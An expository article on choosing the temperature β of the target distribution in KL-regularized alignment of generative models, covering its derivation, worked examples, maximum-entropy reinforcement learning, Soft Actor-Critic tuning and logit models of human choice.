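# Choosing the temperature of the target distribution when aligning generative models

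## What is the temperature of a target distribution?

The temperature of the target distribution, written β, is a number that sets how far a reward can change the probabilities a generative model had before alignment training. A generative model answers a prompt, for example with text or an image, by sampling from a probability distribution over possible answers. Developers usually train the model in two stages, first to imitate a large body of existing data and then to give the answers people want more often. The model at the start of the second stage is the reference model. The target distribution is what the second stage would produce if its optimization worked perfectly. In the most common methods, each answer's target probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

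A low β gives a sharp target, in which reward largely decides which answers are likely, while a high β gives a target close to the reference model. The name "temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula describes how particles spread over energy levels. Nearly all of them sit in the lowest level when the system is cold, and they scatter across levels when it is hot. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace the formula in statistics to work by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and by Csiszár in 1975. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the training objective behind it to optimal control theory. Ziegler and colleagues adopted that objective for language models in 2019.

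### From the training objective to the target

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to answer y, and q(y) the probability that the model being trained gives to it. The reward r(y) is a score for the answer, usually from a second model trained on human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. It is a proxy reward because it only stands in for the quality that developers care about.

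Two measures describe distributions. Entropy, H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y), is the spread of a distribution: zero when one answer is certain, log n when n answers are equally likely. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved from p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / p(y) ]

The divergence is zero when the model's distribution matches the reference and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A model that always gives an answer to which the reference assigned a probability of 1% has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the reference assigns equal probability to n answers, the divergence is log n − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of the model's distribution, so penalizing divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

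Alignment training commonly maximizes the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference:

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p)

The penalty keeps the model from forgetting what it learned in the first stage. To find the best q, write out the divergence and collect everything under one sum, with −β in front:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) [ log ( q(y) / p(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

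J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / ( p(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities p(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one. Call their sum Z, assume that it is finite, and divide by it. The result is a proper distribution, the target:

pᵦ(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting Z·pᵦ(y) into the denominator gives

J(q) = −β KL(q‖pᵦ) + β log Z

The last term does not depend on q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals pᵦ. The target is therefore the unique maximizer, and its score is β log Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the DPO method of training directly on preference data, gives essentially this derivation for language models. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies the same identity to both the outputs and the noise of generators that turn random noise into an output.

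Because of this identity, maximizing reward with a penalty is the same task as matching a distribution. Dymetman points out that this holds even when the model cannot represent every distribution, because among those it can represent, a higher J still means a smaller divergence from pᵦ. This does not guarantee that training comes close to the target. Also, an answer with zero probability under the reference has zero probability in the target, however high its reward.

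Sampling can also approximate the target without further training. Soft Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, proved that the resulting distribution is never farther from the reference than the target is, and it approaches the target as N grows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a related approximation for its measurements, computing target weights over a pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt.

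### Three answers at several temperatures

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, e ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives unscaled weights of 0.70, 0.788 and 0.074. Dividing the weights by their sum, 1.562, gives the second row below.

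| β | A | B | C | Mean reward | Divergence from reference (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.63 | 2.68 | 0.71 |
| toward 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.61 | 0 |

At β = 1, the target scores log 1.562, or about 0.45, on the training objective. The unchanged reference scores 0.31. A model that always answers C scores 2 − 4.61 = −2.61, because the penalty of 4.61 is larger than the reward of 2. At β = 0.25, always answering C is nearly optimal, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.96 for the target.

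As the temperature falls, the entropy in the table first rises and then falls. The reference favours A so heavily that a mild push toward reward evens out the odds, and a stronger push concentrates them again. A target with a lower temperature can therefore have more variety than the reference.

The top and bottom rows show the limits. As β grows, every multiplier approaches 1 and the target returns to the reference. As β falls toward zero, all probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. If several answers tie, they share the probability in the proportions the reference gave them. For binary rewards, where an automatic verifier marks each answer right or wrong, Dymetman shows that this limit is the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. But if β is exactly zero, the objective scores every mixture of correct answers the same, including a model that always gives the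 same correct answer.

For any two answers a and b, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

log [ pᵦ(a) / pᵦ(b) ] = log [ p(a) / p(b) ] + [ r(a) − r(b) ] / β

In this formula, β is the reward advantage that multiplies the odds between two answers by e. When two answers have equal rewards, no value of β changes the odds between them. When the less likely answer has the higher reward, the two become equally likely only when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability under the reference. As β falls, B overtakes A at β = 1/log(0.70/0.29), about 1.13, and C overtakes A at 0.47 and B at 0.30. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, tested the rule in a small simulation with two well-rewarded groups of answers. The predicted crossing was at about β = 0.132, and the trained model's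 preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

### Why the number needs a reward scale

Reward affects the target only through r(y)/β. Doubling every reward in the example, to 0, 2 and 4, while keeping β at 1 gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.63 and 0.16, the same as the original rewards give at β = 0.5. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the target, because the constant cancels in Z. A value such as β = 0.1 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how widely the rewards spread. The same is true in reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, where *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) notes that only the ratio of temperature to reward scale determines how much an agent explores.

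One remedy is to standardize the rewards within each group of samples before forming the target. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that does this when training image generators and robot controllers. Standardizing makes results less sensitive to the scorer's units. But if it means dividing by the group's standard deviation, the temperature in the original units is proportional to that deviation, so a group whose rewards barely differ gets a much sharper target, in those units, than a group whose rewards differ a lot.

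Even with the reward scale fixed, the effect of β depends on the reference model. Dymetman writes that β has "no transparent meaning" and works through an example in which a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. For 90% of the target's answers to be right, β must be 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, 0.45 if it is right half the time, and infinite if it is already right 90% of the time. Phan and colleagues found the same dependence with eight possible outputs and rewards between 0 and 1. At a given temperature, the target stayed fairly close to the reference when high-reward outputs were already common, and moved much farther away when they were rare.

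### Gaussian rewards and the KL budget

A simple case shows how temperature, reward and divergence fit together. Suppose that the reference model answers a prompt many times and that the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The density of reward s is then proportional to exp(−(s − m)²/2σ²). The target multiplies it by exp(s/β), which adds s/β to the exponent, and completing the square gives

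−(s − m)²/2σ² + s/β = −(s − m − σ²/β)²/2σ² + a constant

Rewards under the target are again Gaussian with the same spread, but their mean is higher by

gain = σ²/β

The ratio between target and reference probabilities depends on an answer only through its reward, so the divergence between the two distributions over answers equals the divergence between the two bell curves. For Gaussians of equal spread, that is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ²:

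K = σ²/(2β²)

Eliminating β leaves

gain = σ√(2K)

With σ = 1, a temperature of 1 raises the mean reward by one unit with a divergence of half a nat, 0.5 raises it by two units with 2 nats, and 0.25 raises it by four units with 8 nats. Each doubling of the gain quadruples the divergence. The slope of the gain as a function of the divergence K is σ/√(2K), which equals β. The temperature is therefore the rate at which mean reward increases per nat for a small increase in divergence. This holds for any reward distribution, as differentiating mean reward and divergence with respect to 1/β shows.

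The square root is close to a general upper limit on the gain in reward. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no model at divergence K from the reference, however it is trained, can gain more than σ√(2K) if the rewards under the reference have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Heavier tails can loosen this bound, and for one class of them it has an additional term proportional to K.

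Real rewards are only roughly Gaussian, and the formulas are least reliable at low temperatures, where they depend on answers the reference model almost never gives. In the three-answer example, σ is about 0.48. At β = 1, the formula predicts a gain of 0.23, and the actual gain is 0.29. As β falls toward zero, the predicted gain grows without limit, but the actual gain never exceeds 1.69, the gain when every answer is C.

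Some methods cap the KL divergence at a budget K instead of setting β. When the cap binds, the best distribution is the same target with β chosen so that its divergence equals K, as both Mroueh and Phan et al. show. In the Gaussian case, this β is σ/√(2K), so a budget of 2 nats implies β = 0.5 when σ is 1 and β = 1.5 when σ is 3. The budget therefore sets the temperature indirectly and, unlike a fixed β, adjusts it automatically to the reward scale.

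### Sampling temperature, and the letters in the literature

Users of language models know a different temperature, the sampling temperature T, which controls how random a finished model's output is. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, sampling at temperature T raises the probability of every possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, without using a reward.

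The three answers show the difference if each is a single token. Sampling the reference model at T = 0.5 gives A about 0.85, B 0.15 and C 0.0002. A lower T favours whatever the model already found likely, whereas a lower β favours whatever scores well. The two interact once training is over. Sampling the β = 1 target at T = 0.5 gives 0.44, 0.56 and 0.005, while a target with β = 0.5 would give C a probability of 0.16. The algebra explains the gap:

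pᵦ(y) to the power 1/T is proportional to p(y)^(1/T) · exp( r(y)/(βT) )

Halving T halves the effective β and squares the reference probabilities. For rare answers, the squaring outweighs the stronger reward. For answers of many tokens, the relation is only approximate because T is applied to each token separately.

Raising the reference to a power and rescaling it gives a tempered reference. Wang and colleagues temper the reference deliberately, setting its exponent separately from the weight on the reward. With an exponent of zero the reference has no influence, and with a very large one the target concentrates on the reference's most likely answer. Tempering can also be a side effect of the training objective. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if training adds an entropy bonus with weight η to the KL penalty, the target becomes proportional to p(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp( r(y)/(β+η) ). When η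 equals β, this replaces the reference probabilities with their square roots and doubles the temperature.

Inconsistent notation makes this harder to follow. In much of the literature, β multiplies the reward, so a large β means a sharp target, the opposite of its meaning here. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026), lecture notes on the technique behind many image generators, follows that convention. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses η for the same multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses α for the weight on entropy, which is a temperature in the sense used here but without a reference model. The table also includes *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), whose interpretation of the target comes next.

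| Work | Temperature (β here) | Inverse temperature (1/β here) |
|---|---|---|
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | β | |
| Korbak and colleagues | β | |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | β | |
| Dymetman | β | λ |
| *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* | α | |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | α (entropy only) | |
| Mroueh | λ with subscript Δ, under a KL budget | β |
| Wang and colleagues | λ, in the introduction | β (α is the power on the reference) |
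| Lu | | β |
| Phan and colleagues | | β |
| *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* | | η |

From here on, λ stands for choice precision, which is how consistently a person picks the better of two options. This differs from what λ means in both columns.

### The target as a Bayesian posterior

The derivation shows which distribution the objective favours, but not why anyone should want it. Korbak and colleagues offer a reason based on Bayesian inference, in which one multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result to get a posterior. They read the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence that the reward provides, and the target as the posterior. On this account, the KL penalty turns reward maximization into an update of existing beliefs, rather than merely restraining reinforcement learning. Without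 the penalty, the optimum is a model that produces only the highest-scoring text.

In their appendix, the authors define the evidence as an event, roughly "this output is as it should be", whose probability given the text y is exp(r(y)). Rewards must therefore be zero or negative. If r(y) is the log-probability that y is inoffensive, the posterior is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Bayes' rule then requires β to be 1. Lu likewise observes that generating an image that fits a label means tilting the original model by the log-likelihood of the label, at a temperature of 1.

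Other values of β then amount to counting the evidence more or less than once. If one text has a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive and another has a 0.3 chance, the evidence at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 3. At β = 0.5 it multiplies them by 9, as if two independent judges with the same error rates had both passed the text. At β = 2 it multiplies them by only 1.7.

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of their view as separating the choice of posterior from its approximation, since either can fail by itself. A badly chosen β is a failure of the first kind, so better training can't fix it. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak's doctoral thesis (2024), builds on this view and treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as one special case of matching a model to a chosen distribution. Some choices of distribution need no temperature.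 If a chatbot must never curse, the evidence reduces the probability of texts with curses to zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all others unchanged.

Most rewards are neither absolute nor log-probabilities of a well-defined event. A reward model might score one answer at 3.1 and another at 2.4, and Bayes' rule does not determine whether that gap is strong or weak evidence. The appendix sets β to 1 and notes that any other value can be absorbed into r. This is correct, but choosing β then becomes choosing the units of the reward. The Bayesian form also cannot rule out any value of β, because for any bounded reward and any β, one can subtract the highest reward and define an event with the required probabilities. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings. They also note that it does not explain why expected reward rises roughly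 in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The Gaussian formulas reproduce this relation for a series of targets with decreasing β, but β does not appear in gain = σ√(2K), so the relation does not determine where on the curve to stop.

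## How does maximum-entropy reinforcement learning set its temperature?

Before anyone applied it to language models, the same temperature appeared in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a family of methods used mainly for robots and simulated control tasks. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Standard methods look for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and if the agent can observe the full state, some policy without any randomness achieves it. Maximum-entropy methods add a bonus for randomness at every step:

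J(π) = E Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + β H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

Most papers in this field write α for β. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) give two practical reasons for the entropy bonus. It makes the agent explore more widely, and it lets the agent keep several good ways of doing a task instead of committing to one.

The maximum-entropy objective is the KL-regularized objective with a uniform reference. With n actions, the entropy bonus equals β log n minus β times the KL divergence. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, note that the two objectives differ only by a constant. This holds only if the number of steps does not depend on the policy. If an agent can end a task early, the entropy version adds a bonus of up to β log n for every step it continues, and the KL version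 does not.

### Soft values

An action's reward now is only part of its worth, because the action also affects what the agent can do later. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, with future entropy bonuses included. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, show that the best policy and the value of a state are then

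π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

V(s) = β log Σ exp( Q(s, a)/β ), summed over actions

V is the soft value, which corresponds to β log Z for the target distribution. The policy is proportional to exp(Q/β). For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, an integral replaces the sum.

If an agent has two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, then at β = 0.1 the soft value is almost exactly 1, the larger Q-value, and the agent nearly always takes the better action. At β = 1 the soft value is 1.31 and the better action has a probability of 0.73. At β = 10 the soft value is 7.44, of which 6.92 is entropy bonus, and the better action's probability is only 0.52. At very high temperatures, the agent therefore values states mainly for the number of options they leave open.

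### From taxi routes to probabilistic inference

An early version of the method worked on the reverse problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, f, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns, and assumed that a driver's reward was a weighted sum of these counts. Many distributions over routes reproduce the average counts in the drivers' data. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, on the principle that it adds no preferences beyond those in the data. It has the form

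P(route) ∝ exp(θ · f)

where θ holds the reward weights. There is no temperature in this formula because the weights absorb it, so fitting the weights to behaviour also fits the temperature. Drivers who nearly always take the best route produce large weights, and erratic drivers with the same priorities produce small weights in the same proportions. With data from 25 drivers and over 100,000 miles, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance of the real one on average, compared with 72% for a prediction of the fastest route.

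An example in the same paper explains why soft values depend on the number of options. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A simpler rule, which scores each turn by the best route that follows it, gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. The soft value corrects this by adding β log 2 to the value of the shared turn, which doubles its odds at any temperature.

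Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derived the maximum-entropy policy from Bayes' rule, much as Korbak and colleagues later did for language models. Levine defines an event at each step, "this step is optimal", with probability exp(r). Given that every step is optimal, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is proportional to its probability in the environment multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. Replacing exp(r) with exp(r/β) yields the entropy bonus with weight β. But Levine, too, notes that the reward can absorb any temperature, so the derivation explains the form of the policy but does not determine the value of β.

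The derivation is more complicated when the same action can lead to different states, because assuming success then also means assuming good luck. The expected value of the next state becomes β log E[exp(V/β)], which favours the best outcomes. If an action leads to a value of 0 or −10 with equal probability, its average is −5, but at β = 1 this formula gives −0.69. The agent would therefore prefer the gamble to a certain −2, and its optimism increases as β falls. Levine avoids this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change, which restores the ordinary average. The problem doesn't arise when a model writes a single answer, because each state is just the text so far plus the chosen token. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) identifies another shortcoming in Levine's framing and reinterprets a different algorithm,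 K-learning, as a modification that handles the statistical side of learning about an unknown system.

### Automatic tuning in Soft Actor-Critic

The Soft Actor-Critic algorithm trains one neural network to choose actions (the actor) and others to estimate Q (the critics). In its first version, users controlled the temperature by rescaling the reward. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that this scale was the only setting that needed tuning in practice and the best value differed between tasks. When the scale was too small, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward.

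Later the same year, Haarnoja and colleagues automated the choice. They argued that a fixed temperature is hard to get right even within one task, because the size of the rewards changes as the policy improves. Their method fixes a target entropy H₀ instead and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose average entropy is at least H₀. To solve such a constrained problem, one attaches a price to the constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier. For a single step, the problem becomes

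min over β ≥ 0, max over π, of E[r] + β (H(π) − H₀)

For any fixed β, the inner problem is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, so the price of entropy is the temperature. The derivative with respect to β is H(π) − H₀, and a gradient step of size η is

β ← β − η (H(π) − H₀)

β rises when the policy's entropy is below the target, which gives randomness more weight in the objective, and falls when entropy is above it. The algorithm alternates these updates to β with updates to the actor and critics. The convergence proof for this alternation assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the method worked well on all their benchmark tasks without separate tuning.

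For example, if two actions have Q-values that differ by 1 and the target entropy is 0.347 nats (half the maximum of log 2), the policy must choose the better action with probability 0.89. The log-odds are then log(0.89/0.11) = 2.09. These must equal the Q-value gap divided by the temperature β, so β is 1/2.09, or about 0.48.

Doubling all rewards widens the gap to 2. At the old temperature, the better action's probability would rise to 0.985 and the entropy would drop to 0.08 nats. This is below the target, so β rises to 0.96, where the probability is 0.89 again. The policy is unchanged because the temperature has doubled along with the gap.

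The target applies to the entropy averaged over states, so the policy can be more random in states where the better action is less clear. If an agent spends half its time in a state where the gap is 0.5 and half in one where it is 2, a single β of about 0.52 meets the same target. The better action then has a probability of 0.72 in the first state and 0.98 in the second. Haarnoja and colleagues rejected a fixed entropy for every state because it would rule out this difference.

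### Why that entropy?

The method removes the dependence on reward scale, but someone still has to choose H₀. In the two-action case, a target of 0.1 nats gives the better action a probability of about 0.98 and a target of 0.6 nats gives it 0.71, and the update reaches either target equally well.

Haarnoja and colleagues set the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They list this value among their settings without deriving it. Others have adopted the same rule. For example, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) uses −18 for an underwater vehicle whose controller has 18 outputs.

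The target can be negative because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is −1 when w is 0.37. Haarnoja and colleagues scale actions to lie between −1 and 1, so a target of −1 per dimension is the same entropy as choosing uniformly within about 18% of the range. On a scale from −10 to 10, the same target would allow less than 2%. The rule therefore depends on the units of action instead of the units of reward. It is also equivalent to a KL budget. An entropy of −1 corresponds to a divergence of log 2 + 1, or 1.69 nats, per dimension from a uniform reference over the allowed range, or about 10 nats per step for HalfCheetah.

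*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) criticizes another feature of the update, which in practice holds entropy at what was meant to be only a minimum, instead of continuing to maximize it. The paper's alternative lets the required entropy vary by state. This made simulated agents more robust to disturbances, but they sometimes did worse than with the usual method when there were none. The paper calls for a lower bound with a better theoretical basis.

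### Temperature as insurance

Robustness is one principled reason to want a certain amount of entropy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximizing reward plus entropy also maximizes the worst-case reward over a certain set of changed reward functions. The proof requires finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability.

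For a single choice among n actions, the result amounts to the following. An adversary who knows the policy replaces the reward r with r̃, subject to a cap c on the damage:

β log [ (1/n) Σ exp( (r(a) − r̃(a)) / β ) ] ≤ c

The lowest expected reward that the adversary can force is then

E[r] − β KL(π‖uniform) − c

Since c is a constant, the maximum-entropy policy does best against the adversary. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.48, this policy takes the better action 89% of the time and secures 0.72 − c, whereas always taking the better action secures only 0.67 − c.

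With the cap in this form, a higher temperature enlarges the set of reward changes the adversary can make. Suppose c = 1 and the adversary cuts the reward of only one of two actions. The largest possible cut is 1 when β is close to zero, 1.31 at β = 0.5 and 1.66 at β = 2, and it approaches 2 as β grows. This is because the cap limits the largest cut to any action at low temperatures and the average cut across actions at high temperatures. A high-temperature policy is therefore protected against a larger cut to the reward of a single action.

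In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that raising the temperature shrinks the set for a given reward function. They call this somewhat surprising. The results differ because their version omits the factor 1/n, so the guaranteed reward includes the whole entropy bonus. This bonus grows with β, and fewer reward functions can meet a higher guarantee. They add that a larger set is not always better, since the only policy robust to everything may be one that does nothing.

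The result for changes in the environment's dynamics, such as a heavier load or a new obstacle, needs stronger conditions. Rewards must be positive, and the randomness in the environment must have finite entropy. The agent must also train on a more pessimistic reward, which is the logarithm of the original reward divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state. This entropy is constant if the environment is equally noisy everywhere, but otherwise it is hard to estimate. Under these conditions, the training objective is a lower bound on worst-case performance across environments close enough to the original. A lower bound doesn't show that the trained policy is the most robust one.

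Another budget, ε, determines how close is close enough. For discrete states and actions, Eysenbach and Levine prove that ε is at least the policy's average entropy multiplied by the number of steps, so raising β raises this minimum. They suggest that the target entropy in Soft Actor-Critic has the same function. But a target such as −6 would make the minimum negative, so it would guarantee nothing.

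Their experiments broadly support the theory. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck at several values of β, then displaced the puck 20 steps into each test. All the policies did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the highest temperature coped with large displacements. In a task where the arm had to insert a peg in a hole, they moved the hole in the most damaging direction. The maximum-entropy policy still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, while the standard policy failed. Both failed with larger shifts. Under the theory, the amount of entropy to require depends on which disturbances are expected. It did not supply a universal temperature, and the values used ranged from 0.01 for pushing the puck around an obstacle to 10 for pressing a button.

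### The same temperature in generative models

A generative model differs from these agents mainly in its reference, which is a trained model rather than a uniform distribution. *Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) had already combined an entropy bonus with a KL penalty. Its reference was a delayed copy of the policy, chosen to keep training stable. When the reference moves, the effects of reward accumulate. Ten exact updates at β = 5, each using the previous result as its reference, move the policy as far as one update at β = 0.5.

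Trust-PCL trains on an equation that the best policy satisfies along every path. For a fixed reference p and a model q, it follows from taking the logarithm of the target distribution:

log Z + log q(y) − log p(y) − r(y)/β = 0

Here y is a whole sequence of steps, such as the tokens of an answer. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and Scimeca, 2024) introduced relative trajectory balance, a method for diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. The method adjusts q and Z to bring the square of the equation's left side to zero. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C at β = 1, log Z is 0.45. Before training, when q equals p, the left side is 0.45 for A, −0.55 for B and −1.55 for C. Training lowers the probability of A and raises the other two until the left side is zero for all three.

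Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* that relative trajectory balance is the older method in different notation. Multiplying its equation by β turns log Z into β log Z, which is the soft value of the starting state, and gives the Trust-PCL error. The two squared errors therefore differ only by a factor of β², so they have the same optimum at the same temperature. The factor can still affect training. At β = 0.1 the relative trajectory balance loss is 100 times larger, so with plain gradient descent a step size that suits one version may not suit the other.

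The equivalence also explained an apparent failure of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Venkatraman and colleagues had compared relative trajectory balance with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on a reference made of 25 Gaussian clusters, which the target weighted unequally. Relative trajectory balance recovered the target, but the reinforcement learning algorithm missed some of the clusters. Deleu and colleagues attributed this to the rewards along each path, which did not add up to the score of the finished sample, so the algorithm was optimizing for a different distribution. With the reward corrected and the same kind of training data, it matched the target as accurately as relative trajectory balance did.

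## What does temperature mean in a model of human choice?

Most rewards for generative models come from people's choices between answers, and the standard model of such choices has a temperature of its own. It assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Under this model, the logit rule, the probability of choosing option a from a set is

P(a) = exp(λ u(a)) / Σ exp(λ u(b)), summed over the options b in the set

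Here u(a) is the utility of a, or how much the person values it, and λ is choice precision. The formula matches the target distribution for a uniform reference, with λ in place of 1/β. Developers set β, but they must estimate or assume λ because it describes people.

For two options, the logit rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing the better option equal λ times the gap in utility. If the gap is 1, a person with λ = 0 chooses at random, one with λ = 1 chooses the better option 73% of the time, and one with λ = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. A person with λ = 1 also chooses the better option 95% of the time when the gap is 3.

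### Two derivations of the logit rule

The idea of noisy choice comes from psychology. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe experiments in which subjects had to say which of two lights was brighter. Subjects rarely made mistakes when one light was much brighter, but their accuracy fell toward one half as the difference shrank. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom for such choices that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available.

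We can choose any option o as a reference and define v(a) as the ratio of P(a) to P(o). By the axiom, this ratio is the same in every set that contains both options. Since probabilities sum to one, P(a) equals v(a) / Σ v(b), where the sum is over all options b in the set.

To connect v to utility, suppose the odds between two options depend only on their utility gap, through an increasing function g. The odds of a over c are the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c, so g(x + y) = g(x) g(y). The only increasing functions with this property are g(x) = exp(λx) for positive λ, which gives the logit rule.

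The economist Daniel McFadden built much of the modern statistics of choice on a different derivation. In a random utility model, people always choose the option that seems best at that moment, but they perceive each option's utility with random noise. Let the perceived utility of b be u(b) + ε(b)/λ, where each ε(b) is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, so it falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

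Write w(b) for exp(λ u(b)) and W for the sum of these weights. Multiplying perceived utility by λ gives λu(b) + ε(b), which falls below x with probability exp(−w(b) e^(−x)). For a to win with a score of x, its own score must be x and every other score must be lower. Multiplying the probabilities adds their exponents, so the density of this event is

w(a) e^(−x) exp(−W e^(−x)) = [ w(a)/W ] · W e^(−x) exp(−W e^(−x))

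The part after the square brackets is a probability density, so it integrates to one, and the probability that a wins is w(a)/W, which is the logit rule again. A Gumbel variable has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the noise in perceived utility has a standard deviation of 1.28/λ. For a utility gap of 1, this standard deviation is larger than the gap at λ = 1 and less than half the gap at λ = 3.

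Both derivations have trouble with near-duplicates. Suppose a person is indifferent between answers A and B, and a third answer copies A except for one comma. The logit rule gives each answer a probability of one third, but a person who sees the two copies as the same answer would still choose B half the time. Luce's axiom excludes this behaviour. So does the assumption that noise is independent across answers, because a person who misjudges one copy would misjudge the other in the same way.

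### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) extended noisy choice to this case in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities follow from the expected payoffs of the available actions, and those payoffs follow from the other players' choice probabilities. With the logit rule, everyone chooses uniformly at random when λ is zero. As λ grows, the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

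Goeree and colleagues use the following game as an example. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let q be the probability that Row plays Up and p the probability that Column plays Left. Up earns Row 10p − 1 on average and Down earns 1 − 2p, a gap of 12p − 2. Column's gap between Left and Right is 2 − 4q. A logit equilibrium must satisfy both

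log [ q/(1 − q) ] = λ(12p − 2)

log [ p/(1 − p) ] = λ(2 − 4q)

The solution is q = 0.60 and p = 0.49 at λ = 0.1, q = 0.76 and p = 0.26 at λ = 1, and q = 0.63 and p = 0.18 at λ = 3. In the Nash equilibrium, q is 0.5 and p is 1/6. The Nash value of q would still be 0.5 if the 9 were a 90, because q only has to make Column indifferent. In laboratory games of this kind, people play Up more often when its payoff rises, as the noisy model predicts.

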